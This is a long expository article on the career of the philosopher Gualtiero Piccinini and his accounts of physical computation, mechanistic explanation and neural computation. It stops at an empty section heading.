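# Gualtiero Piccinini: the career and work of a philosopher of mind and computation

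## Education, university posts, editorial work and honours

Gualtiero Piccinini (born in Italy in 1970) is an Italian-American philosopher who studies what it takes for a physical system to compute, and whether brains do it. He is a Curators' Distinguished Professor and holds the Florence G. Kline chair in philosophy at the University of Missouri in Columbia. He moved there in 2024 after nineteen years at the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL), a separate campus of the same state system. His books include *Physical Computation* (2015), *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020) and, with Neal Anderson, *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). *2026 Covey Award Winner*, the notice of his latest prize from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), lists his specialities as theories of computation, neuroscience, psychology and the human mind.

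Computationalism is the view that the brain is a computing system and that its computations explain cognitive capacities such as perceiving, remembering and reasoning. Most cognitive scientists accept some version of it, Piccinini wrote in a grant abstract now in the database Grantome, but they mean very different things by it. Some think the brain resembles a desktop computer that runs programs, others think each network of neurons computes its own function, and others look for computation inside single nerve cells. There is also a dispute about what a good explanation of a cognitive capacity has to contain. A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts, their activities and their organisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates organisation with a sandpile and a mantle clock. The grains of sand can trade places without changing the pile's mass,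 while the clock depends on how its parts fit together. A functional analysis breaks a capacity into simpler capacities without specifying which parts carry them out. For example, a psychologist might divide memory for past events into encoding, storage and retrieval. A mechanist would also ask which brain structures do each job and how they work together.

Piccinini thinks that explaining how neural mechanisms perform the relevant computations already explains cognition, with no separate psychological level left to fill in. Much of his career, including the people he has associated with and the institutions he has set up, follows from his wish for philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists to work together on one problem.

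### Education

He started university as an engineering student. In UMSL's *In the spotlight* (2017), a magazine profile, he describes himself as "a thoughtful kid" whose parents told him to think for himself. His father was a research engineer, and Piccinini planned to go into environmental engineering and "solve the world's environmental problems." In the summer after high school, he picked up Umberto Eco's *Foucault's Pendulum*, a novel full of philosophy and history. He found it very hard to follow and wanted to understand everything he was missing. That autumn he changed his major to philosophy.

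Piccinini told this story to a university magazine decades after the event, so it may be tidier than what happened. It fits his later career fairly well, though, since he never went far from science. He told the same magazine that science and philosophy share an origin in "the quest to understand what we experience". In his view, scientists run experiments and build theories, and philosophers can help people think clearly about the results.

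Piccinini took his BA in philosophy and cognitive science at the University of Turin in 1994, with highest honours. That year the Italian journal *Rivista di Filosofia* published his discussion of *The Emperor's New Mind*, the physicist Roger Penrose's argument against the idea that a computer could have a mind. The regional government of Sardinia awarded him a doctoral scholarship in 1995–96 and renewed it for six more academic years.

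Piccinini went to the Department of History and Philosophy of Science at the University of Pittsburgh for his doctorate. According to his 2025 curriculum vitae, he was a teaching assistant there by the autumn of 1997, for a course called "Mind and Medicine". He spent four summers teaching philosophy of science to high-school students at the Pennsylvania Governor's School for the Sciences, and in 2002 he taught two courses, one of them on science and religion, at the state prison in Pittsburgh.

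The dissertation grew out of a paper Piccinini wrote for a class with the philosopher Ken Manders, who urged him to continue it. In *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2003), he traced the early history of computationalism and then proposed an account of what makes something a computing mechanism. He defended the dissertation on 20 June 2003 and received the degree that August. Peter Machamer, a philosopher of science, directed the work, and Piccinini said he owed him the most. The other committee members were John Earman, Paul Griffiths and John Norton, all from Machamer's department, and G. Bard Ermentrout, a professor of mathematics.

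Piccinini's acknowledgements mention two other debts that reveal more about where his ideas came from. One is to Carl Craver, who was writing a dissertation on mechanisms in neuroscience when Piccinini took up his own topic. Machamer advised them both, and Craver's curriculum vitae lists him as the chair of his committee. Piccinini recalls jokingly asking Craver to do a good job so that he could use the conclusions in his own research. He adds seriously that Craver's dissertation did influence him, as did later work, including a 2000 paper by Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver. In 2011 Piccinini and Craver published a joint paper on how psychology and neuroscience fit together. Piccinini also contributed a chapter to a 2017 volume on Machamer's way of doing history and philosophy of science.

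The other debt is to Jerry Fodor, the philosopher best known for arguing that thinking is computation in an inner language. Piccinini wrote that he got more insight into computational theories of mind from Fodor's works than from anyone else's, and that if he had moved the debate forward, he owed it "to a large extent to how I responded to Fodor's writings." Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neurological details do not matter for understanding how the mind computes. Piccinini disagreed, and at the end of his dissertation he proposed that evidence from neuroscience should settle the disputes about computationalism.

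### University posts and grants

From 2003 to 2005 Piccinini held a James S. McDonnell postdoctoral fellowship at Washington University in St. Louis, in a programme that combines philosophy, neuroscience and psychology. In November 2004 he organised a workshop there on computational modelling and explanation in neuroscience, and gave a talk titled "Computational Explanation in Neuroscience". Two years later he edited a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese* under the same title.

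He joined UMSL in 2005 and stayed until 2024. According to his curriculum vitae, he started as assistant professor and became associate professor in 2010 and full professor in 2014. It also lists him as chair of the philosophy department from 2011 to 2014 and as its director of graduate studies from 2018 to 2023. In 2019 he became Curators' Distinguished Professor, a promotion UMSL announced in its department news. The title is named after the Board of Curators, which governs the University of Missouri system.

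At UMSL, Piccinini also belonged to the Center for Neurodynamics, whose director is the physicist Sonya Bahar. He joined in 2009, according to his former UMSL homepage, and served as associate director from 2015 to 2024. UMSL's faculty page still listed him in that role in the spring of his last year there. Through the centre he gained a scientific co-author in Bahar, with whom he wrote on neural computation. He was also affiliated with Gender Studies from 2015. The only editorial work visibly connected to that affiliation is a 2018 issue of the journal *Humanities* on rape and trauma, which he edited with the philosopher Michelle Ciurria.

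His teaching was much broader than his research and included metaphysics, existentialism and phenomenology, bioethics, and a first-year course called "Science vs. God". He taught "Minds, Brains, and Machines", the introductory course closest to his own work, six times between 2005 and 2022 and again in his first term at Columbia. He also directed eighteen master's theses at UMSL. Several were about neural representation, while others covered Thomas Aquinas on the afterlife, the insanity defence for psychopaths and, in 2024, large language models' trouble with logical reasoning.

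Piccinini moved from the University of Missouri-St. Louis to the University of Missouri in Columbia in autumn 2024, according to Daily Nous' *Piccinini from Missouri-St. Louis to University of Missouri*. He kept the rank of Curators' Distinguished Professor and received the Florence G. Kline chair in 2025. He has become director of graduate admissions at Columbia and is supervising a doctoral thesis on the constructionist theory of emotions. Before the move, he had supervised only one doctoral student to completion, a student in Santiago, Chile, who wrote on computational mechanisms in cognitive neuroscience and had two other advisers.

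Most of his visiting posts were short. He returned to Turin in May 2007 and June 2009 as a visiting assistant professor at the Politecnico, the city's engineering university, and taught a graduate seminar called "Computation and Nature". He was a fellow of the Institute for Advanced Studies at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in May 2011, a visiting professor at Washington University in the spring of 2015, and a visiting fellow at the Australian National University in July and August 2023. IACAP calls the Jerusalem and Australian stays visiting professorships, but Piccinini's more modest description of them as fellowships is probably the one to follow.

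His two largest grants were Scholars' Awards from the US National Science Foundation, worth $123,495 for 2009–10 and $166,757 for 2017–19, according to his curriculum vitae. The 2009 project aimed to clarify the different notions of computation and show how each might apply to a nervous system. One of the assumptions listed in its abstract on Grantome is that whether cognition is computation is an empirical question, ultimately to be settled by neuroscience. In the project report, Piccinini concluded that the nervous system does compute in a broad sense, but not in the way digital computers do. A neuroscientist, an electrical and computer engineer, two philosophers and two graduate assistants took part in the project. The 2017–19 award was titled "Explaining Cognition Mechanistically".

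Piccinini also received smaller grants from within the university. The University of Missouri Research Board gave him $10,000 in each of 2006, 2008 and 2013, and UMSL gave him two research awards of a little over $10,000 each, one of them shared. Philosophers mainly need time for their research, so grants of this size mostly pay for relief from teaching and for assistants.

His output grew quickly in the later UMSL years. He had one book and 44 articles in 2017, according to the magazine profile. By 2025 he listed four books, an edited volume and 65 articles, although the 65 include book chapters, commentaries and replies to critics.

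### The blog, the societies and the editing

In December 2005, a few months into the UMSL job, Piccinini founded Brains, a group blog on the philosophy of mind. He ran it until November 2012, and it is still active. The blog let philosophers debate unfinished work within days, whereas a published reply to a journal article can take years. On his old homepage, Piccinini calls it "the premier group blog in the philosophy of mind". The Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* interviewed him for an article about scientists' blogs in January 2008.

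Piccinini founded the St. Louis Area Philosophy of Science Association with Craver, who teaches at Washington University, and Kent Staley of Saint Louis University. The three founders came from different universities in the city. Piccinini has been the association's secretary since 2009 and organised its 2013 meeting.

Piccinini helped to found the International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind and was its first president, in 2022–23. The society covers the philosophy of psychology, neuroscience and mind, areas that have often had separate meetings. He gave his presidential address online in November 2023 and called it "Cognition: The Modern Synthesis", apparently after the modern synthesis in biology, which joined genetics to the theory of evolution. He spoke at the society's online meetings again in 2024 and 2025. The society has remained active since his presidency,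 and PhilPeople's *Upcoming events* listed its fourth annual conference for 4–6 November 2026.

As an editor, Piccinini has concentrated on work that connects philosophy and brain science. Since 2010 he has been editor-in-chief of Springer's book series "Studies in Brain and Mind" and has edited "Neuroscience and Its Philosophy", a collection in *Synthese* that takes submissions all year round. He was philosophy editor of the *Journal of Cognitive Science* from 2009 to 2019. For most of that decade he also oversaw the philosophy of cognitive science for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research.

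He joined the editorial board of *Minds and Machines* in 2024 and sits on the boards of *Humanities*, *Open Philosophy* and *The Rutherford Journal*, which covers the history and philosophy of science and technology. He has reviewed regularly for *Cognitive Science* since 2015. He and Johannes Brinz are preparing an issue of the journal *Philosophy of AI* on neuromorphic systems, machines built to work more like nervous tissue.

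Piccinini served on three committees of the American Philosophical Association (APA): one on academic careers (2007–10), one on lectures, publications and research (2011–14), and one on philosophy and computers (2017–18). He has judged applications for the National Science Foundation, and since 2014 he has been an evaluator for the *Philosophical Gourmet Report*, a ranking of graduate programmes in philosophy.

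### Honours

Piccinini has received four awards, three of them from bodies that deal with philosophy and computing. IACAP gave him its Herbert A. Simon Award in 2014. According to IACAP's *2026 Simon Award Winner*, the prize goes to scholars at an early stage, roughly within ten years of the PhD, whose original research is likely to reshape debates in the field. Piccinini was eleven years past his doctorate, near the current limit. He gave his prize lecture, "Computation and the Metaphysics of Mind", in Thessaloniki in July 2014. Two of his regular co-authors have since won the same award, Andrea Scarantino in 2017 and Corey Maley in 2024.

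The K. Jon Barwise Prize followed in 2018. The APA and its committee on philosophy and computers give it to a member who has made significant contributions to that area over a long period. Piccinini delivered the prize lecture at the APA's Pacific Division meeting in April 2021, under the title of his 2020 book, *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*. He also received UMSL's Chancellor's Award for Research and Creativity in 2019, the year of his Curators' professorship. That award reflects his standing on campus more than in the discipline.

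In 2026 IACAP gave him the Covey Award, its prize for senior scholars with a substantial record of innovative research in computing and philosophy. Earlier winners include John Searle, Margaret Boden, Luciano Floridi, Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir. Copeland and Shagrir had both commented on Piccinini's dissertation work more than twenty years earlier. Judging by the association's lists of winners, he is the first person to receive both the Simon and Covey awards.

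The board cited his work on computation and cognition and on the philosophical relevance of cognitive neuroscience, and it praised his "sustained role in leading and organizing the philosophical community". The praise is partly formulaic, since the board used the same words about Vincent Müller, the 2025 winner, but Piccinini's involvement in a blog, a regional association and an international society supports it. IACAP scheduled the keynote address that comes with the award for its conference at the University of Kansas in Lawrence on 15–17 July 2026, and announced it without a title.

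## Historical studies and the definition of computation

The historical half of Piccinini's dissertation runs up to 1946 and draws partly on the unpublished papers of the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Piccinini included this history because he thought the rival versions of computationalism had a common origin, and that studying it would show how they came to differ.

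### McCulloch, Pitts and Turing

Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, argues that the modern computational theory of mind came from McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts, although philosophers often credit Alan Turing with it. In 1936 Turing described imaginary devices, now known as Turing machines, that read and write symbols on a tape by fixed instructions. McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", was the first to use Turing's mathematics to explain thinking. Turing later called the brain a "digital computing machine", but only in passing, and he knew of their theory.

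McCulloch had been working towards it for a long time. By his own account, in the mid-1920s he imagined "psychons", the smallest possible mental events, each of which either happened or did not. In 1929 it occurred to him that the all-or-none pulses of nerve cells might be these events, and that cells exciting and inhibiting one another might be performing logical operations. He got stuck on closed loops of cells, where a pulse seemed to be one of its own causes, and solved the problem only after he met Pitts in the early 1940s. The story of the psychons depends on McCulloch's memory, since Piccinini found no record of them from the time.

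Piccinini points out that a group of biophysicists around Nicolas Rashevsky in Chicago was already doing mathematics on networks of nerve fibres before McCulloch and Pitts published their 1943 paper, which is often described as the start of neural network research. The paper was new in using logic and computation. McCulloch and Pitts simplified neurons until they could match logical inferences to neural events, and they assumed that each pulse had the content of a proposition. Piccinini doubts that anyone would now accept either step in its original form, although many people still accept the conclusion. He also notes that, contrary to a common claim, McCulloch and Pitts did not prove that their networks could compute anything a Turing machine can. They recognised that the networks were less powerful.

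In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann took McCulloch and Pitts to have shown that a neural network could carry out anything one can describe completely and unambiguously. In *The Mind as Neural Software*, Piccinini suggests that this misreading helped bring pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes, into philosophy. By 1967 Hilary Putnam was writing that everything is a kind of Turing machine "under some Description". If everything computes, saying that the brain computes doesn't distinguish it from anything else.

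Another popular way to argue for computationalism was to appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function a person could calculate by a step-by-step method. In his dissertation, Piccinini rejects every such argument. The thesis is about which functions are calculable, and it does not establish whether a given process in the brain is a calculation.

Part of the dissertation had already appeared in 2003 as a paper on Turing and the "mathematical objection". Kurt Gödel, Turing and others had shown that no finite set of rules generates all the truths of mathematics. Mathematicians can invent new rules, so, according to the objection, a machine with a finite set of instructions cannot match them. On Piccinini's reading, Turing conceded more of this than people usually think. Turing did not believe that a Turing machine could reproduce a human mind,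 but he thought a digital computer might, because it could change its own programs much as people invent new rules. Piccinini calls this the most effective reply he knows. It requires some of the changes to come from outside, through learning, because a computer that gets no outside input and rewrites its programs by a fixed rule is still equivalent to some Turing machine.

### The mechanistic account

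The mathematics of computability does not determine which physical objects compute, as Oron Shagrir notes in his *Review of Physical Computation*. Piccinini answers that question with his mechanistic account. He called it the "functional account" in his dissertation and still wrote of a "functional analysis of the mechanism" in the 2004 draft of *Computation Without Representation*, but in the version published in 2008 he wrote of mechanistic explanation. *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* quotes the one-sentence version from his book *Physical Computation* (2015), which defines a physical computer as a mechanism whose function is to perform physical computation, defined in turn as "the manipulation of a medium-independent vehicle according to a rule".

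In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) explains a computer mechanistically by dividing it into processors and memory, then into registers and circuits, and finally into logic gates, which turn one or two digits into another. An engineer can explain how a gate works through electronics, but not through smaller computations. On this account, the weather and the solar system are not computing mechanisms because they have no parts with functions.

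The function of a part is what it is for. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping is their function. This lets Piccinini explain mistakes. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 is adding badly, and it would be odd to say it is correctly computing something else. In 2007 he left open what gives a thing its function. Piccinini (2015), in *Does Computation Require Representation*, says that functions are causal contributions to the goals of organisms, and that they depend on what a thing can do now. A calculator therefore has a function because it helps people do sums. His 2017 chapter with Corey Maley develops this account of function. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they wanted a single theory of function for psychology and neuroscience that would cover mechanisms with many levels. The mechanistic account needs such a theory because without one, "the function of computing"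 might mean whatever an observer chooses to see in a system.

A vehicle is a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change inside it and leave. It is medium-independent when only differences along some dimension matter, so that another material could carry it. Morse code works with sound, light or electric current. Digestion depends much more on its materials. Piccinini concludes that bites of food make poor digits, because the gut sorts food by its chemistry and destroys the order in which it arrived.

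The rule must apply to every input and give a result that depends on the input. Putting words in alphabetical order is one such rule. A truly random number generator produces digits without computing them, because no rule determines which digit comes next. Some automatic looms run programs but do not compute, because they perform the same operations whatever material they are given.

The definition may be too broad. In a comment on the 2015 post, a reader, Eric Thomson, suggested that it might count simple enzymes as computing. Piccinini replied that some people think bacteria compute and that he did not know enough about bacteria to say. He regards the question as empirical. This is consistent, but it means that the boundary of computation could end up far from where most people would put it.

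He had a list of tests for any such account. *Computing Mechanisms* sets out six, and *Physical Computation* keeps them:

- Whether a system computes, and what, should be a matter of fact.
- The account should say how computations explain behaviour.
- It should count clear cases, such as calculators and digital computers.
- It should leave out clear non-cases, such as hurricanes and stomachs.
- It should allow for miscomputation.
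- It should explain why some computing systems can do more than others.

Piccinini uses his list of tests against rival accounts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that a computing system must contain representations of the rules it follows, which would exclude many simple Turing machines. Robert Cummins held that anything that computes executes a program, which hides the difference between a simple automaton and a programmable computer. Piccinini took the tests from the practice of computer scientists, so they naturally suit an account modelled on the same practice. He admits that some cases are borderline and is content to classify them by the best account. In a review of *Physical Computation*, Rescorla praised the book's range and its "extensive knowledge of computing practice".

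### Computation, meaning and information

Most philosophers of computation have held the semantic view, on which computational states are identified by what they represent. Piccinini objects that a computer can alphabetise meaningless strings of letters, so its states need not represent anything, though in practice they usually do. Another reader suggested that computation always needs a mind to interpret it. Piccinini replied that minds could not then be computational, because each would need a further mind to interpret it.

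In papers from 2010 and 2011, Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino apply the same thought to information. Cognitive scientists often use "computation" and "information processing" interchangeably. Piccinini and Scarantino argue that a system can compute without processing information, as the alphabetising computer shows, but cannot process information without computing in a generic sense. Information can pass from ink to sound to voltage, so a system that processes it has to work on vehicles that do not depend on one material, and doing that by a rule is generic computation.

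The term "generic" marks a change in how Piccinini used the word "computation". In his papers of 2007 and 2008, it meant digital computation, the manipulation of strings of discrete symbols. *Computing Mechanisms* leaves out analog computers, which work on continuously varying quantities, and suggests that they share the name "computer" partly by historical accident. With Scarantino, he made digital computation one kind of generic computation, alongside analog computation and any other rule-governed manipulation of medium-independent vehicles. The wider definition fits ordinary usage better and makes it easier to defend the claim that the brain computes, since the brain no longer has to work like a digital machine.

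### One gate, two functions

If meaning does not determine what a system computes, the system's physical workings must. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. The last two columns below are truth tables for this gate, with the voltages labelled in opposite ways.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High = 1, low = 0 | High = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
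| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0, the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. Nothing inside the gate makes either labelling the right one. Shagrir concludes from such cases that a system's mechanism alone does not determine which function it computes, and that we have to look at what its states represent.

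Piccinini replies that the two labellings are "merely notational variants" of one computation. The gate treats its voltages the same way whatever anyone calls them, and that pattern is objective. This seems right for the simple gate. The mechanism fixes the pattern in the first three columns, but on this view we can no longer say that the gate computes AND rather than OR.

Shagrir has a harder case, a gate with three voltage levels. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If high is 1 and low is 0, the gate computes AND when medium counts as 0 and OR when medium counts as 1. These two readings group the voltages differently, so they differ in more than notation. Piccinini can say that digits belong to the same type only if the mechanism treats them alike, in which case this gate has three digits and computes neither function. He can also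 look at the larger machine, since he holds that what a component is depends on what it contributes to the mechanism around it. If the next component responds only to high voltage, medium and low belong together. But the larger machine may also allow two groupings. Shagrir still thinks the problem is open, and *On Egan's Conception of Computation* ends with him asking how another philosopher, Frances Egan, would deal with it.

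### Does everything compute?

Putnam and John Searle raised a more sweeping version of the worry. If a system computes whenever we can pair its physical states with the steps of a computation, and there is no limit on the pairing, then any object can be matched to any computation, because every object passes through a huge number of physical states. Piccinini calls this view unlimited pancomputationalism, and in *Does Every Physical System Compute* he gives the example of a piece of the Berlin Wall that runs Microsoft Word. Putnam and Searle thought the view made computationalism empty, but Piccinini thinks their definition of computing was bad, because computer scientists use evidence to find out what a machine computes.

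A more modest view is that every system performs at least some computation. Against this, Piccinini distinguishes computational modelling from computational explanation. A meteorologist can simulate a hurricane on a computer, but the computations take place in the computer. The hurricane moves because of heat and air pressure, whereas a calculator's display changes because of computations inside the calculator. A successful simulation is therefore no evidence that the simulated system computes. A pancomputationalist could accept this and still say that rocks compute in some weak sense. Piccinini can accept that too, but he denies that rocks and livers compute in the sense that phones do. He says that this idea "just sounds preposterous" and asks why nobody has ever got a rock to do a useful computation.

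### *The Physical Signature of Computation*

In the 2024 book, Piccinini returned to the mapping between physical and computational states. His co-author, Neal Anderson, is an electrical and computer engineer at the University of Massachusetts. Their main requirement is that the physical states carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states do. Anderson and Piccinini call this physical-computational equivalence in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*.

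For example, a machine might keep track only of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s, while another object keeps a separate mark for every digit it has ever received. If we grouped all the object's patterns with an odd number of 1s and called that group "odd", the labels would change at the right moments. But the mapping fails because each pattern also records the whole history of inputs, so the physical states carry more information than the state "odd" does. In a proper memory circuit, the exact voltage within the range for "odd" carries no further information about earlier inputs.

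Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains how Anderson and Piccinini grade mappings as weak, robust or strong. A weak mapping matches physical states to computational states and makes every computational step correspond to a lawful physical change. A robust mapping also requires equivalence, and a strong one further requires that an agent could use the system to compute. Anderson and Piccinini count a system as computing if the mapping is robust. They argue that unlimited pancomputationalism offers only weak mappings, and that the modest version fails too. They also deny that the universe is made of computations, partly because they think consciousness involves more than computation.

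Equivalence also bears on Shagrir's gates. In the three-level gate, if medium counts as 0, a low output shows that both inputs were 0, but the label 0 alone would not show this. The physical states carry more information than the labels, so this grouping appears to fail, and the grouping that gives OR fails for a similar reason. Swapping the labels on the simple gate doesn't change the information, so Piccinini still needs his reply about notation there.

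Kersten calls the book "a clear triumph" but finds some of it difficult to read, and would have liked more on how neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use computational models. He also wonders whether the mechanistic account is now obsolete. Miłkowski raises much the same question in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out* (2024) and is puzzled that mechanisms return in the chapter on the mind. Anderson and Piccinini answer that the two accounts complement each other. The robust mapping shows that a system computes, and the mechanistic account adds that computing is its function. This answer is reasonable, though it gives functions a smaller role than they had in 2015, when Piccinini used them to exclude rocks from the class of computing systems.

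Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, doubts that we need a general distinction between what computes and what doesn't. In Curtis-Trudel's analogy, the same cards can be counted as fifty-two cards or as one deck, yet nobody thinks this makes counting trivial, because we know which question we are asking. Anderson and Piccinini reply that both counts capture something real about the cards, whereas the mappings behind unlimited pancomputationalism are arbitrary and capture nothing about how a system works. The reply is persuasive about those mappings, but it is less clear that it answers Curtis-Trudel's suggestion that scientists could choose good computational descriptions case by case, without a general test.

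Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Case Against Medium Independence*, attacks the assumption, present in all of Piccinini's work on computation, that computation is medium independent. She argues that a medium-independent code is wasteful because a system must use resources to stop its other physical properties from interfering. She compares it to sending messages with a flock of sheep by fencing them into fixed paths. Letting the sheep roam and slowly learning to read their movements would take fewer resources, but then we could not replace them with goats. She thinks the brain evolved in this less wasteful way. Anderson and Piccinini agree that any particular implementation depends on its material, which affects its speed and energy use, but they deny that the computation itself must depend on it. They point to engineers who build brain-like chips out of inorganic materials. Chirimuuta's argument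 about resources does not rule that out, but the chips support Piccinini's view only if they reproduce what matters in the brain's signals, and she doubts that anyone can separate that from the rest of the biology.

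## Work that draws on neuroscience

Piccinini thinks that evidence about the brain can settle whether computationalism is true, provided we first define computation precisely. In *The Resilience of Computationalism* (2010), he explains why the theory has survived so many objections. Some critics say that computation cannot produce consciousness or understanding. He replies that it could still explain much of cognition, which is all most computationalists claim.

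Other critics point to differences between brains and computers. Piccinini thinks their method is sound but that they have applied it too loosely. Brains use chemical signals as well as electrical ones, for instance, but engineers can build computers out of many materials. Neurons are active even without input, but what a computer does also depends on its internal states. Piccinini proposes to work out which properties a process needs to count as computing, and then to check whether neural processes have them. On his old research page at UMSL, he accepts that if the brain lacks the mechanisms a computational theory requires, the theory is false, at least for living things.

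### Psychology as a sketch of mechanisms

This test makes sense only if facts about the brain constrain theories in psychology. Many philosophers have denied this. On their view, functional analysis is a complete kind of explanation, and a psychologist can explain memory without knowing anything about neurons.

Piccinini and Craver reject this in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011). If a functional analysis is right, something in the brain must have each of the simpler capacities, and these things must work together to produce the whole. So the psychologist has already described a mechanism but left out some of its structure. Piccinini and Craver call such a description a mechanism sketch. Adding the missing structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post on the Brains blog, Piccinini concluded that psychologists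 and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

Working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a short time, is a good test case for this. In one common task, a monkey stares at the centre of a screen while a light flashes somewhere else. After a delay, usually between 1 and 40 seconds, the monkey has to look at the place where the light was. In a functional analysis, the monkey registers the location, holds on to it and then turns it into an eye movement.

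In *Neural Representations Observed* (2018), Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist at Duke University, and Piccinini review experiments that supply some of the missing parts. Most of the neurons that researchers recorded in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept firing during the delay, and each responded to particular locations. Their firing might have reflected the planned eye movement rather than the memory of the light. To find out, researchers had monkeys look away from the remembered location on some trials. They found that 59 per cent of the neurons tracked where the light had been, and 25 per cent tracked the movement. After damage to the prefrontal cortex on one side, monkeys had trouble looking towards remembered locations on the opposite side, but they could still look at a light that stayed on.

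So at least one part of the brain corresponds to the step "hold on to the location". Neurons in the parietal cortex, further back, also keep firing during the delay, but distracting images disrupt them much more easily. The psychologist's single step may therefore be several processes, and the neuroscience corrects the sketch as well as completing it.

The best-known defence of psychology's autonomy comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that a psychological theory is about algorithms and representations. What carries them out does not matter, they said, just as the same program can run on different machines. An anonymous reader of Piccinini's recent work gave the argument its strongest form, writing that even if neurons are messy and graded, huge populations of them may still make up a "virtual machine" that handles discrete symbols by rules.

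In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, a report that has circulated since early 2025, Piccinini argues that running an algorithm requires a suitable architecture, meaning processors, memory and a way of fitting them together. Engineers can make logic gates from vacuum tubes or silicon, but a machine with nothing that works as a logic gate cannot run an ordinary digital program. In computer engineering, a virtual machine is itself a set of stored data and instructions. It needs memory with addresses and separate processors to run it, and Piccinini says that nervous systems have none of this.

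The reply works against virtual machines in the engineer's sense. It is less effective against a looser version, in which the activity of many neurons settles into discrete states without a stored program. But we would have to study the brain to find out whether that happens, so even this defence gives up much of the autonomy it was meant to protect.

Knoll defends a more moderate position in a 2018 issue of *Minds and Machines*. Piccinini reports in his introduction to the issue, *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2018), that Knoll lets neuroscience inform psychology but thinks some computations have causal powers that the underlying neural states lack. Piccinini's account of levels rules this out, because he holds that a higher-level property is an aspect of the lower-level state that realises it and so has no powers that the state lacks. Different lower-level states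 can share an aspect, so he allows that creatures with different brains could share a psychology.

He also denies that a good mechanistic explanation has to include every detail. "Mechanistic Abstraction", a 2016 paper he wrote with Worth Boone, argues that even complete mechanistic explanations usually leave things out, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. This view makes the 2011 argument more plausible but also brings Piccinini closer to his opponents, who wanted psychologists to be free to ignore most of the biology.

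Two later papers criticize the argument itself. *Psychology and Neuroscience* (2022) objects that Piccinini and Craver make a claim about what functional analyses are, but support it with views about what good explanations ought to be. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the dispute may depend on what tasks are. If we can specify a task independently of any mechanism, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. "Look where the light was" seems to describe the monkey's task whatever is going on in its head. Piccinini could reply that this only tells us what needs explaining. That seems right for the task as a whole, but less clearly right for the smaller tasks a psychologist divides it into.

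### Why spikes are neither digital nor analog

In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), Piccinini and Bahar examine what neuroscientific evidence shows about computational theories. Neurons communicate mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that either happen or don't. McCulloch and Pitts treated a spike as a 1 and its absence as a 0, so in their theory the brain is a digital machine.

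Piccinini's definition of digits requires more than discreteness. Digits must come in a limited number of types that the system can reliably tell apart, and they must form a string with a definite order. A spike is easy to tell from no spike, but to write a series of spikes as a string of 1s and 0s, we have to divide time into slots. Shorter slots give a longer string with more 0s for the same spikes. One of these strings could be the right one only if the slots mattered to how the brain works, and Piccinini wrote in 2010 that no mainstream study had found any that did. The brain's workings depend on how often neurons fire, or on fairly precisely when they fire, and both vary by degrees.

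A series of spikes is not an analog signal either, since it consists of separate all-or-none events, whereas the voltage in an analog computer can take any value within a range. Piccinini points out that a neuron's firing rate, often called analog because it can rise and fall gradually, cannot take every value within a range either. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that typical neural signals are graded like analog ones but consist of discrete units, and that neural computation is therefore *sui generis*, a kind of its own. They think that it needs its own mathematics and that psychologists should replace or reinterpret theories that rely on other notions of computation.

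It would probably count against the digital half of this argument if researchers found a clock in some part of the brain, with receiving neurons that responded the same way to a spike anywhere within a given tick. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), another post on the Brains blog, Piccinini allows that some neural signals may be digital or nearly so.

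The analog half of the claim depends more on definitions. Many cells in the retina signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so the claim can only be about typical signals. Corey Maley, Piccinini's regular co-author, argues that the brain is an analog computer, and Piccinini agrees with the main conclusion under Maley's definition of "analog".

Piccinini argues that these neural processes are computations because the rules they follow depend on the frequency and timing of spikes, which a different material could reproduce. Chirimuuta's objection to medium independence applies to this claim. If the effect of a spike depends on the surrounding chemistry in ways that nobody can separate out, the signals are not medium-independent vehicles, and by Piccinini's definition the brain would not be computing.

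Navneet Chopra, a reader of the blog, complained that calling neural processes "neither digital nor analog" does not explain what they are. Piccinini replied that mathematical theories of neural computation already describe them in detail. The complaint is a fair criticism of the label, which defines neural computation mostly by what it is not.

### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

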